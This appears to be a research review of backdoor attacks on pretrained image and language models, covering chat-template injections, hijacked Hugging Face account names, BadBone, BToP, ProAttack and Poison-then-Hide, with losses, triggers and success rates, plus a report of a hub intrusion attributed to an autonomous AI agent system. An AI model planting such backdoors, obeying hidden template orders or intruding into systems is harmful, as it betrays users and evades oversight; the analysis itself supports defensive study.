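The other three models had altered chat templates. A chat template is a short piece of code that arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. When a particular phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a hidden order to download and run a script. The order was aimed at AI agents that can operate a computer. Like a backdoor, this attack stays inactive until its trigger appears, but it is written in readable text outside the weights, so anyone who opens the template can see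 it.

The attacker behind the two Windows cases also changed the templates, but only on 26 November, some days after uploading the models. The changed templates made the models output a request for users to run a command that unpacked the hidden program. A user who checked the templates before that date would have found nothing wrong.

### Hijacked account names and the hub itself

Software usually requests a model by an address of the form "publisher/model". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the vacant name and upload a different model under the old address. Programs that still requested that address would then fetch the replacement.

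The problem is harder to notice if the publisher moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the user's software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update the address it uses. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the software downloads the stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry. They registered abandoned names that the catalogues still listed, uploaded models containing their own code, and gained access to the cloud environments that ran them. They also found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects. The researchers reported the problem to the companies. Google now scans daily for models whose publisher no longer exists and blocks their deployment. The demonstration used malicious code, but an attacker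 could deliver backdoored weights by the same route.

Someone who broke into the hub could replace a model without touching the publisher's account. In July 2026, intruders got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems using a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). The intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models.

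A hub can look for this kind of tampering by comparing its files with earlier fingerprints, but this cannot expose a backdoor that was already in the weights when the publisher uploaded them.

### Has anyone found a weight backdoor in deployed use?

In the incidents above, investigators found malicious programs, altered templates and vacant account names, but no confirmed weight backdoor. Help Net Security states that researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, but this doesn't rule out that someone has found a different weight backdoor in a working product.

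The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, because investigators are much less likely to find them than malicious code. Malicious code has recognisable features, such as the web address it fetches further instructions from, and Düzgün could search 3.27 million repositories for suspicious files without running any models. Weights are millions or billions of numbers with no readable meaning. To look for a backdoor in them, an investigator usually has to run the model many times or analyse it in detail, and Yang and colleagues found that most of their backdoored models passed the published defences they tried.

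The chance of finding any backdoored backbones on a hub depends heavily on the quality of the test. Suppose a hub holds ten of them and someone tests them all. If the test has a 90% chance of catching each one independently, the chance of missing all ten is one in ten billion. If it has a 10% chance, the chance of missing all ten is about 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Victims are also unlikely to notice an attack, because a misclassified image looks like an ordinary mistake, and pixel-prompted classifiers make many of those without any attack. Stolen passwords, by contrast, lead to stolen money, which people investigate.

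Still, weight backdoors may be rare in practice, because most criminals have easier ways to make money. A password stealer works on any suitable computer and pays off at once. To profit from a weight backdoor, an attacker needs a victim who uses the model for something valuable, and usually has to get the trigger into that victim's inputs. The attackers with the best reason to use a weight backdoor are probably those with a particular target, such as a system that checks identities or screens content.

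## How can a backbone be made to misbehave only after prompt learning?

An attacker can imitate the victim's later prompt training, then adjust the backbone's weights so that a trigger works on prompted images. Yang and colleagues did this with BadBone, and in their main experiment the trigger made the model classify 98.66% of images as the attacker's chosen class. They have weaker evidence that the backdoor stays hidden until the victim trains a prompt, and the altered backbone differs measurably from a clean one.

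### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in BadBone supplies the backbone, through a public site or directly to a client. They can start from a clean model that someone else trained, so they don't have to pre-train one. They also have some of the original pre-training images and shadow data for the task they expect the victim to choose. The victim trains the prompt alone, on clean data.

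Yang and colleagues set the attacker three goals. The backbone should stay accurate on its original task and, once prompted, on the victim's task, or the victim would reject it. On images with the trigger, it should give the wrong answers the attacker wants. The backdoor should stay dormant until a learned prompt and the trigger appear together, which the researchers call "prompt-and-trigger co-activation".

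The last goal is difficult because the attacker has to plant behaviour that depends on a prompt nobody has trained yet. The attacker therefore trains a substitute prompt.

### The two alternating phases

In the CIFAR-10 example, the label mapping translates the backbone's "goldfish" into "automobile". An attacker who wants every marked photograph to come out as "automobile" therefore needs the backbone to give "goldfish" the highest of the ten scores whenever a bordered photograph contains the trigger. BadBone pursues this in two phases:

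1. **Imitation.** The attacker freezes the backbone and trains a border on the shadow data, as the victim would.
2. **Poisoning.** The attacker freezes the border and trains the backbone's weights on three sets of images. The first contains shadow photographs with the trigger, all labelled "automobile". The second contains shadow photographs without the trigger and with their correct labels. The third contains ImageNet photographs with their original labels.

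Poisoning changes the backbone, so a victim who trained a border on the poisoned backbone would get a different border from the attacker's. The attacker therefore returns to the first phase, trains a new border for the changed backbone and poisons the weights again. At the end, the attacker discards the border and publishes only the backbone.

The poisoning phase minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

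L = γ·L(trigger) + β·L(clean) + α·L(pre-training)

Each loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the labels in its set of images. The weights γ, β and α balance the three losses, and Yang and colleagues made them equal in their main experiments. The first two losses apply to the whole prompted model. The third presumably applies to the backbone alone, because the ImageNet labels cover 1,000 classes and the label mapping keeps only ten.

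For example, given a photograph of a bird, the clean loss trains the backbone to output "white shark", which the mapping translates into "bird". If the photograph has a white square in the corner, the trigger loss trains the backbone to output "goldfish" instead. The two inputs differ only in the square, so the backbone learns to choose between the outputs based on whether the square is present.

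For an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do, the attacker changes only the labels in the first set. Shifting each label to the next class, so that automobiles become birds and birds become cats, caused errors on 92.38% of triggered images with a ResNet-18 backbone. Random wrong labels caused errors on only 65.06%, probably because they give the network no consistent rule to learn.

Yang and colleagues describe the alternation as an approximate solution to a bi-level optimisation problem, in which the best answer to one problem depends on the solution of another. Here, the attacker's best weights depend on the victim's border, which itself depends on the weights. Solving the problem exactly would require repeating the victim's entire training after every small change to the weights. Alternating avoids this by treating the border as fixed while the weights change.

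*PETA* (2023) had already described an attack on language models that plants a backdoor while simulating the small add-on the victim will train. BadBone's claim to be the first attack of its kind is limited to image backbones with visual prompts, so it still holds.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 79.72% after one round of imitation and poisoning and 97.64% after two. Further rounds changed little. An attacker who imitates the victim only once therefore gets most of the effect. The researchers report no version without imitation, so their results don't show how much the attack depends on it.

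### What each loss contributes

Yang and colleagues removed losses one at a time to see what each does. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 as the victim's task and ImageNet as the original task.

| Losses used in poisoning | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a prompt | Accuracy on ImageNet, without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean backbone) | 54.10% | 69.76% |
| Clean only | 93.04% | 6.62% |
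| Trigger only | 10.48% | 3.13% |
| Trigger and clean | 86.02% | 5.78% |
| Trigger and pre-training | 10.50% | 66.54% |
| All three, with double weight on trigger | 87.10% | 65.67% |

With the trigger loss alone, the attack success rate is 100%, but the prompted model is useless. Its accuracy is 10.48% on a task with ten equally common classes, about what a model would score if it answered "automobile" for nearly every photograph. The poisoning data contained nothing to train it to answer differently for unmarked images. Yang and colleagues report its ImageNet accuracy as 3.13% in one place and 0.10% in another, and either figure means it has lost its original ability.

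The clean loss is presented as a way to preserve accuracy, but it also makes the attack depend on the trigger. With only the other two losses, accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained at 10.50%, so the backbone was probably still giving the attacker's answer with or without the white square trigger.

The pre-training loss preserves accuracy on the original task. Without it, ImageNet accuracy falls to 5.78%, because the network learns to predict only the first ten classes. A user who tried the backbone on a few ordinary photographs would notice the problem immediately.

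The clean loss used alone creates no backdoor. Its attack success rate was 10.24%, about the share of automobiles in the test set.

### How often the attack succeeded

The main experiments used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and BiT-M, a version of ResNet-50 pre-trained on a larger collection of images, as backbones. The victim's task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) or EuroSAT (satellite images of ten kinds of land use). The trigger was a white 10 × 10 pixel square in the bottom right corner, covering 0.2% of the enlarged image.

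For each task, the researchers gave half of the training images to the attacker and half to the victim. This favours the attacker, who would rarely have a random sample from the victim's own collection.

The table gives the results for ResNet-50 when the attacker targeted one class, which was "automobile", the digit 1 or "annual crop". The figures for a clean backbone are in brackets.

| Victim's task | Attack success rate | Accuracy with a prompt | Accuracy on ImageNet |
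|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.66% (12.44%) | 91.04% (51.58%) | 72.03% (76.15%) |
| SVHN | 99.19% (22.96%) | 93.16% (57.91%) | 71.90% (76.15%) |
| EuroSAT | 96.92% (10.68%) | 95.48% (75.68%) | 72.03% (76.15%) |

BiT-M gave almost the same result on CIFAR-10, with an attack success rate of 98.92%, compared with about 11.5% for the clean model. Across all three backbones and tasks, the untargeted attacks caused wrong answers on 92.38% to 97.80% of triggered images.

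These success rates include images that already belonged to the target class. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts only images from other classes whose predicted label changes to the target when the trigger is added. Excluding target-class images alone makes little difference to BadBone's main result. The target class, automobiles, makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so even if all of them counted towards the 98.66%, the rate among the other images would be (98.66 − 10)/90, or 98.5%.

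The attack also worked when its design changed. With ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.04% of images when the square was in the centre, and on 96.90% when the target was "cat" instead of "automobile". Larger squares generally worked better, though they are easier to see. The success rate was 98.60% with only 1,000 triggered training images and 91.44% with 10,000. Yang and colleagues report no error bars for these figures, so differences of a few points may be chance variation between training runs.

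The attack also worked on a different type of network, a ResNeXt model pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The trigger succeeded on 92.47% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 4.55% for the clean model.

### How much computing the attack needs

Yang and colleagues timed the attack with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. An epoch, meaning one pass through the training images, took 29.23 seconds in the imitation phase and 1,912.19 seconds in the poisoning phase. The attacker trained the border for 100 epochs in the first round and 10 in the second, and poisoned the backbone for 10 epochs in each round:

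- Imitation: 110 × 29.23 s = 3,215 s, or 0.9 hours
- Poisoning: 20 × 1,912.19 s = 38,244 s, or 10.6 hours

The attack took 11.5 GPU-hours in total, which would cost $23 at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. It used at most 15.5 GB of memory, which fits on some consumer graphics cards. ResNet-50 needs more computation per image, so poisoning it should take longer on the same hardware.

The attack could take even less computing time. The processor handled about 855 images a second in the imitation phase, but only 31 in the poisoning phase, where each epoch covers about 60,000 images. Each image therefore took about 27 times as long, although calculating changes to the weights as well as the border should make it take only about one and a half times as long. Something other than arithmetic, perhaps reading ImageNet photographs from disk, probably took up most of the 10.6 hours. Computing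 time is therefore unlikely to deter an attacker.

### Other prompt shapes and other shadow data

The victim may choose a different kind of prompt from the one the attacker imitated. To test this, Yang and colleagues poisoned ResNet-18 using a border prompt, then trained a square patch of pixels on the photograph instead. With the patch in a fixed position, the trigger still succeeded on 97.28% of images, and the model was more accurate on ordinary images than a clean model. Placing the patch in random positions gave broadly similar results. They did not test prompts that insert trained tokens inside the model or generate a new pattern for each image.

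The attack can also work when the attacker's shadow data differs from the victim's images. In one experiment, the attacker used STL-10, which has larger photographs than CIFAR-10 but shares nine of its ten classes, and the researchers reordered its labels to match. After the victim trained a prompt on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 97.64% of triggered images, compared with 17.02% for a clean backbone.

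That figure needs some caution because the paper gives the same success rate, 97.64%, for the ordinary attack with CIFAR-10 shadow data, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The untargeted version of the STL-10 attack was clearly weaker. The prompted model was wrong on 74.74% of triggered images, but it was also wrong on 53.42% of ordinary ones, so the trigger accounts for only about 21 percentage points.

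In a harder test, the attacker used UTKFace, a collection of faces labelled by gender, and the victim again chose CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images was 11.50%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so a victim would discard the model.

The 79.26% figure may also overstate the trigger's effect. The face data have only two labels, so poisoning trained the backbone to answer with the first two classes, which the victim's mapping translates into "airplane" and "automobile". If the model already labelled many unmarked photographs "automobile", the figure would include answers the trigger did not cause. Yang and colleagues don't report the share of unmarked photographs that this same model labels "automobile", which would be a fair baseline.

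### How well hidden is the backdoor?

The altered backbone is worse at its original task. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 76.15% to 72.03%, or about 2,060 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but a user who tested only a few hundred images could easily miss it.

Yang and colleagues describe the original accuracy as well preserved. That is reasonable if the attacker presents the backbone as a new model, since nobody would know what score to expect. It is much less convincing if the attacker passes the backbone off as an ordinary ResNet-50, because anyone can download a clean copy and compare the two.

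Accuracy on the victim's own task is a larger clue. With a prompt, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 51.58% on the clean backbone and 91.04% on the backdoored one. The poisoning phase trained the weights on 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, so the backbone had already learned much of the task before the victim started. Bahng and colleagues found that pixel prompts on unmodified classifiers are usually far less accurate.

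An honest supplier could produce the same jump in accuracy by training the backbone on similar images, so the jump doesn't prove malice. It could even help the attacker, because a user who tries several backbones and keeps the most accurate would choose the backdoored one.

The jump also depends on the shadow data. In the targeted STL-10 experiment, prompted accuracy was 54.16%, almost the same as the clean model's 54.10%. An attacker who lacks images like the victim's would therefore leave less evidence on the victim's task, though ImageNet accuracy still fell from 69.76% to 66.37%.

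The claim that the trigger does nothing without a prompt is based on a separate test. Yang and colleagues put the white square on ImageNet photographs and ran them through the backdoored backbone with no border. It assigned 0.10% of them to "goldfish", the class that the attack uses for "automobile", and a clean backbone did the same. This is the expected rate for a model that ignores the trigger, since goldfish make up one in 1,000 of the validation images. Help Net Security repeated the figure as evidence that the trigger alone has no effect.

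Other results from the same test cast doubt on it. The researchers measured how many of the marked ImageNet photographs each backbone got wrong. The table compares those error rates with the rates for unmarked photographs, calculated from the accuracies they report for the untargeted attack.

| Backbone | Error without the trigger | Error with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 30.24% | 30.62% |
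| ResNet-18, backdoored | 34.07% | 30.62% |
| ResNet-50, clean | 23.85% | 24.16% |
| ResNet-50, backdoored | 28.19% | 24.16% |

The clean rows make sense, because covering a corner of the image should cause a few extra errors. The backdoored rows don't make sense, because they imply that a white square corrected about four in every hundred of ResNet-50's answers and brought its error rate to exactly that of the clean model. The same match, to two decimal places, appears for ResNet-18 and BiT-M.

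More likely, the researchers tested the clean backbones twice or copied the wrong figures into the table. If they tested the clean backbones twice, the 0.10% is not a measurement of the backdoored ones. The trigger may still be harmless without a prompt, but someone would need to repeat the test to confirm it.

Even a correct result would not show that the backbone needs both the prompt and the trigger to misbehave, because the test used ImageNet photographs and the attack targets CIFAR-10. During poisoning, the trigger appeared only on CIFAR-10 photographs with a border. The backbone might have learned to respond to the trigger when there is a border, or when the image looks like one from CIFAR-10. In the second case, the prompt would not be needed. This explanation is plausible because the success of the patch prompts suggests that the exact prompt matters little.

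A simple experiment could test whether the backdoor is dormant without a prompt. A researcher would enlarge CIFAR-10 photographs, add the white square, run them through the backbone without a prompt border and count how many it classifies as "goldfish". Yang and colleagues report no such test. If the count were high, a user with a few images from the task could set off the backdoor before training any prompt. Most of the backdoored models passed the six published defences the researchers tried, but three of those defences examined the model with its prompt already in place, so the failure of those three is not evidence that the backdoor is dormant without one.

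### Does the attacker need to know the task?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the attacker has to know what the victim will use the backbone for and that the victim has to use the expected label mapping. They respond to the first by saying that suppliers often help clients choose a model and so learn about the task. They add that the STL-10 experiment shows the attacker doesn't need the victim's own data.

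The reply is persuasive when a consultant or contractor prepares a model for a particular client, but less so for a public site, where the supplier doesn't speak to the people who download the model. An attacker there could guess a common task and wait for someone with that task to download the model, but the face experiment suggests that a wrong guess produces a model nobody would keep. BadBone is therefore a greater threat to the known clients of a dishonest supplier than to all users of a popular backbone.

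### What if the victim uses another label mapping?

The poisoned backbone responds to the trigger with "goldfish", which becomes "automobile" only if the victim's mapping pairs the two. If the victim picks ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random, the chance that "goldfish" is among them is 1%, and the chance that it stands for "automobile" is 0.1%. If the mapping leaves out "goldfish", the prompted model ignores that score and chooses among the classes in the mapping. The trigger might still cause mistakes, but the attacker would no longer control the answer.

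Yang and colleagues concede that the attack may work less well if the victim doesn't use the expected mapping, but they argue that people with little machine learning expertise will probably follow the supplier's recommendation. The expected mapping is also the simplest one available, pairing the two lists of classes in order, so a beginner who copied the standard method from Bahng and colleagues might use it without any advice from the supplier.

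More experienced users have good reason to choose a different mapping. *AutoVP* (2023), a framework for finding the best prompting set-up, selects the mapping, along with other settings, for each task, and some of its mappings combine several ImageNet classes for each new class. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024) calculates the mapping from the user's own data. With border prompts on ResNet-18, this method was more accurate than the other simple mappings on every dataset tested except SVHN. The datasets included CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, so a user with one of BadBone's backbones and one of its tasks could gain accuracy by abandoning the mapping BadBone relies on.

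However, a mapping calculated from data might not stop the attack. The frequency-based method that Chen and colleagues studied pairs classes using the backbone's predictions on the user's images without a prompt. BadBone's poisoning phase has already trained the backbone to classify automobiles as "goldfish". If the backbone also does this without a prompt, the method would pair the two classes again and restore the mapping that the attacker wanted.

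The user might notice the tampering by looking at the mapping table. A clean backbone should match photographs of automobiles with ImageNet's vehicle classes, so a table that pairs automobiles with goldfish and airplanes with tench would strongly suggest that someone had trained the backbone on this task. This follows from how the attack works, but nobody appears to have tested whether the check works in practice. Yang and colleagues tested only the fixed mapping.

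### CLIP and attacks that need less knowledge

Yang and colleagues did not attack CLIP, although pixel prompts work much better on it than on the classifiers they tested. They expect BadBone to work on CLIP's image encoder with a clean loss that instead compares images with texts while the text encoder stays fixed, but they leave this to future work. The label mapping would not be an obstacle, because CLIP doesn't need one.

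*Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, provides some evidence on CLIP from a separate attack. This attack also simulates the victim's adaptation, but as a few steps of ordinary training that changes the model's weights. It then adjusts the starting weights and a faint trigger together so that the trigger works after those steps. To do this, it calculates how each change to the starting weights would alter the outcome of the simulated training, whereas BadBone holds its simulated prompt fixed while it poisons the backbone.

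It also includes a loss for staying hidden, which keeps the model's output probabilities on ordinary images close to those of a clean copy before adaptation. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the trigger worked on 0.28% of images before the victim adapted CLIP with LoRA and on 99.52% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary images was 93.83%, compared with 93.92% for a clean model, a difference too small to raise suspicion. When Li and colleagues removed the loss for staying hidden, the trigger worked on 99.21% of images before adaptation. BadBone has no comparable loss, since its pre-training loss rewards correct labels but doesn't require its probabilities to match a clean model's.

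When the victim used prompt tuning instead of LoRA, the attack success rate was 94.14% and clean accuracy was 90.32%. This shows that an attacker can build a dormant backdoor for CLIP that a learned prompt activates. The result is hard to explain because Li and colleagues attribute activation to regular patterns in how training changes a model's weights, and prompt tuning does not change those weights.

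They also present the attack as needing no knowledge of the victim's task. In their strongest test, the attacker had only ImageNet, and the victims adapted CLIP to five other datasets. The trigger succeeded on more than 99% of images in each. But all five victims used LoRA. In the prompt-tuning test, the attacker had images from the victim's own dataset, though from different classes. It is therefore still unclear whether a learned prompt would reliably activate the backdoor if the attacker knew nothing about the task.

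## Does leaving the backbone frozen keep an existing backdoor alive?

A backdoor already in the backbone usually survives if the backbone stays frozen. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where these backdoors generally still worked after prompt learning. They survived LoRA about as well. Full fine-tuning on clean data weakened many of the same backdoors, but it doesn't reliably remove them, and one recent attack on image models survives it.

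### The argument and its gaps

A backdoor in a backbone links the trigger to some pattern in the model's internal calculations. Prompt learning doesn't change the weights that create this link, so the link remains. Full fine-tuning may break it through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose earlier learning when it trains on a new task.

However, fine-tuning doesn't necessarily break the link. Clean training data don't contain the trigger, so training doesn't directly penalise the attacker's answer. If the trigger is a rare word that never occurs in the victim's data, training never uses that word's vector. The backdoor weakens only if training happens to change weights that the trigger also relies on.

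Frozen weights also do not guarantee that the model will respond to the trigger as before. The prompt interacts with the rest of the input, so it may change the trigger's effect. The user may also train a new output layer, and the attacker does not control how that layer maps the backbone's features to classes.

### Backdoors for tasks the attacker doesn't know

BadBone requires the attacker to guess the victim's task. A task-agnostic backdoor avoids this by controlling the backbone's output vectors instead of any particular class. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents one for RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to fill in blanks. A user can turn such a model into a classifier by adding "It was ___" to a film review and training the model to fill the blank with "good" or "bad".

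RoBERTa-large calculates a vector of 1,024 numbers for the blank and chooses a word on that basis. The attacker picks six rare tokens as triggers, including "cf" and "mn", and assigns each a fixed target vector. They then continue the model's pre-training on 30,000 ordinary sentences, minimising a joint loss:

L = L(pre-training) + L(backdoor)

L(backdoor) = average of ‖F(x, tᵢ) − vᵢ‖

Here F(x, tᵢ) is the vector that the model produces for the blank when sentence x contains trigger tᵢ, and vᵢ is the target vector for that trigger. The pre-training loss keeps the model good at filling ordinary blanks. The backdoor loss is the distance between F(x, tᵢ) and vᵢ, averaged over all triggers and sentences. Reducing it pushes the model's vector toward vᵢ whenever tᵢ is present, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

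The attacker doesn't know the victim's task but can compensate through the choice of target vectors. Each vector is a block of four numbers, two 1s and two −1s, repeated 256 times. The six possible blocks form three pairs of opposites, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). Suppose the victim's classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w·v, where w is a vector it learns and v is the target vector. Replacing v with −v flips the sign, so the two triggers in a pair should produce different classes whatever w is, unless w·v is zero.

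Xu and colleagues tested the model on six tasks, including fake news and hate speech detection. They counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers changed a correct answer, and the average success rate on each task was between 98.1% and 100%. The victims had 16 labelled examples per class, or 64 on two harder tasks, but the rates changed little with 128 examples per class.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning the whole model on a small dataset can leave a backdoor intact. It doesn't test a frozen backbone.

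### Soft prompts on a backdoored language model

In *LMSanitator*, a paper mainly about a defence, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, then froze these backbones and trained soft prompts on clean data for six tasks. One of their three attacks was BToP, the method of Xu and colleagues. The other two, NeuBA and POR, also tie rare words to fixed vectors, but control the vector that summarises the whole text instead of the one for a blank.

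| Position of the trained vectors | Attack | Combinations of model and task | Success rate above 99% | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | BToP | 24 | 20 | 76.33% |
| Every layer | NeuBA | 24 | 9 | 11.11% |
| Every layer | POR | 24 | 10 | 18.76% |

A backdoor can thus remain highly effective after prompt learning, but it doesn't always. In 11 of the 48 combinations with prompts at every layer, the triggers worked on fewer than half of the inputs. Wei and colleagues conclude that prompts at the input are more vulnerable. But they used BToP only with input prompts and the other attacks only with prompts at every layer, so the difference could come from the attacks.

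Some of the high rates also mean little. BERT-base with an input prompt correctly judged whether one sentence followed from another only 54.99% of the time, with or without the backdoor. That is close to guessing, so an attacker gains little by changing its answers.

The attack takes little compute or data. Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes and RoBERTa-large in under 70 on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The attacker can start from a public model and needs only ordinary sentences, 5,000 per trigger for the backdoor and the same number to preserve normal behaviour.

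Using the backdoor takes more effort because the attacker doesn't know in advance which class each trigger will produce. Wei and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a backdoored model, waits for a spam-filtering service to adopt it, and then sends test messages to find a trigger that gets spam through. On a collection of Enron emails, which resembles this case, success rates ranged from 13.10% to 98.78%.

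Wei and colleagues also compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning, using the POR attack on RoBERTa-base and sorting news articles by topic. As the training set grew, the attack's success rate fell gradually on the fine-tuned model but stayed high on the prompt-tuned one. With 6,000 training examples, the prompt-tuned model's output vectors for triggered texts were still close to the attacker's target, while the fine-tuned model's were far from it. This is consistent with the persistence argument, but it covers only one attack, one backbone and one task.

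### Prompt tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning compared

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, then adapted each model on clean film reviews to judge whether a review was positive. The triggers were the rare token "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a particular sentence structure.

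The attacker had different film reviews from the victim's in one setting and the victim's own dataset in the other. The table gives average attack success rates over the three triggers, calculated from the published results.

| Attacker's data | Backbone | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reviews | BERT | 71.3% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| Different reviews | RoBERTa | 27.2% | 86.0% | 92.8% |
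| Different reviews | LLaMA | 31.7% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Victim's dataset | BERT | 70.4% | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| Victim's dataset | RoBERTa | 50.5% | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| Victim's dataset | LLaMA | 76.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Full fine-tuning gave the lowest rate in every row. Prompt tuning and LoRA were much closer to each other than either was to full fine-tuning, and neither was consistently safer than the other. An organisation that replaces soft prompts with LoRA, as IBM did, therefore shouldn't expect the change to remove a backdoor from its backbone.

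Full fine-tuning failed in some cases that the averages don't show. With LLaMA and the 3D-movie sentence, it reduced the attack success rate to 14.19% when the attacker had used different reviews, but left it at 99.67% when the attacker had used the victim's dataset. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the data haven't changed. A model that already fits the victim's data makes few errors on them, so further training changes the weights little.

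They also tested P-tuning v2, which trains vectors at every layer. With RoBERTa and the rare-word trigger, the attack's success rate was only 43.78%, compared with 100% for ordinary prompt tuning. The backbone's weights are unchanged, so the trained vectors must be counteracting the backdoor, and it could return if the user trained a different prompt on the same backbone. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute such drops to catastrophic forgetting, because P-tuning v2 trains more values, but that would require the backbone's weights to change.

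### Why LoRA leaves the backdoor in place

Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that LoRA fails to remove a backdoor mainly because its change to the model's weights is too weak and points in the wrong directions. Researchers have often blamed the small rank of LoRA's matrices, which limits how complex that change can be.

They analyse a single layer with weights W + sBA, where BA is the LoRA update and s is a scaling factor. On an input with the trigger, W favours the attacker's class. The update can still produce the correct class if it favours that class strongly enough to outweigh W, which happens when

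s > [ρ(backdoor) / (ρ(clean) − ρ(trigger))] × [σ(W) / σ(BA)]

The symbol σ stands for a matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The three ρ values, each between 0 and 1, measure how strongly W favours the attacker's class on a triggered input, how strongly the update favours the correct class on a clean one, and how much the trigger changes the update's effect. The formula applies only if ρ(clean) is larger than ρ(trigger).

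Suppose the ρ values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and W can stretch a vector 20 times as much as BA. The threshold is then 0.2/0.4 × 20 = 10, so the user would have to scale up the update tenfold to suppress the backdoor. Luong and Chen define ρ(backdoor) as a minimum strength, but the result holds only if ρ(backdoor) is the actual strength, because a stronger backdoor would need a larger update.

In BERT and RoBERTa, σ(BA) was far smaller than σ(W) across the layers. One reason is that the poisoned models could already do most of the victim's task, which left LoRA little to learn. For example, a BERT model poisoned on film reviews classified 86.19% of product reviews correctly before any adaptation. This fits the LLaMA result, where even full fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor after the attacker had trained the model on the victim's dataset.

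When Luong and Chen modified LoRA to make its weight updates stronger and point in different directions from the original weights, attack success rates fell substantially. Prompt learning adds no such update to the weights, so a prompt can suppress the backdoor only by changing the inputs that reach each layer.

### Training few parameters can also keep a new backdoor out

The same restriction can protect a user whose backbone is clean but whose training data are poisoned. The evidence comes from ProAttack, which was introduced in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023). The attacker adds one readable prompt to some of the positive film reviews in a dataset and a different prompt to all the other reviews. Every label is correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. A model trained on these data learns to associate the first prompt with "positive",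 and the attacker can then use that prompt to make the model classify a negative review as positive. With BERT-base, the attack succeeded on 100% of film reviews.

Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* covers later experiments led by the same researcher, Shuai Zhao of Nanyang Technological University. When the victim used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell substantially and clean accuracy mostly held up. Prompt tuning and VERA, another method that trains few parameters, gave similar results. The attack success rate rose again at higher LoRA ranks.

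Shuai Zhao also led the 2024 study that found LoRA and prompt tuning more vulnerable, and the two findings are compatible. In that study, the backbone already contained the backdoor, and the victim's training could remove it. With ProAttack, the backbone starts out clean and training introduces the backdoor. A method that changes the model less is less likely to remove an existing backdoor or to introduce a new one.

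ProAttack may also be unusually easy to resist. Because its labels are correct, a model can learn them from the words of each review without using the attacker's prompt. When labels are false, the trigger is more useful for predicting them because the ordinary words suggest a different answer. Help Net Security notes that the defence still needs testing against attacks with false labels. Training only a few parameters can still introduce a new backdoor, since attackers have planted backdoors in soft prompts.

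### A backdoor designed to survive full fine-tuning

Older attacks on image models often relied on the victim freezing part of the backbone. Latent Backdoor, from 2019, plants its backdoor in layers that the attacker expects to stay unchanged. Its success rate falls from 99% to 0% when the victim tunes every layer, according to Jin and colleagues. They designed Poison-then-Hide to withstand full fine-tuning. The attacker has shadow data for the victim's expected task and proceeds in three stages:

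1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean backbone on the shadow data to imitate possible victims. They then search for a faint noise pattern that makes these copies choose the target class but doesn't have that effect on the original backbone. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
2. The attacker trains the backbone on shadow images with correct labels, mixed with triggered images labelled as the target class. Additional losses keep the weights and outputs close to those of the original model.
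3. The attacker trains the poisoned backbone to stop choosing the target class when it sees the trigger. The loss reaches zero only when some other class scores at least 2 points higher than the target. The attacker then publishes the result.

In the main test, the attacker started with a ResNet-50 backbone trained on ImageNet, and the victim fine-tuned all of it on RESISC, a collection of aerial and satellite images in 45 classes. The target class was "parking lot". The trigger worked on 99.51% of images after the second stage, 0.01% after the third, and 87.05% after the victim's clean fine-tuning, compared with 22.40% for the best of four older attacks. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on ordinary images was 92.87%.

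The 0.01% figure shows that the published model almost never outputs the target class, but it doesn't show that the trigger has no effect on the model's internal features. The same model classified only 2.09% of ordinary RESISC images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among 45 classes, so its outputs for this task were useless with or without the trigger.

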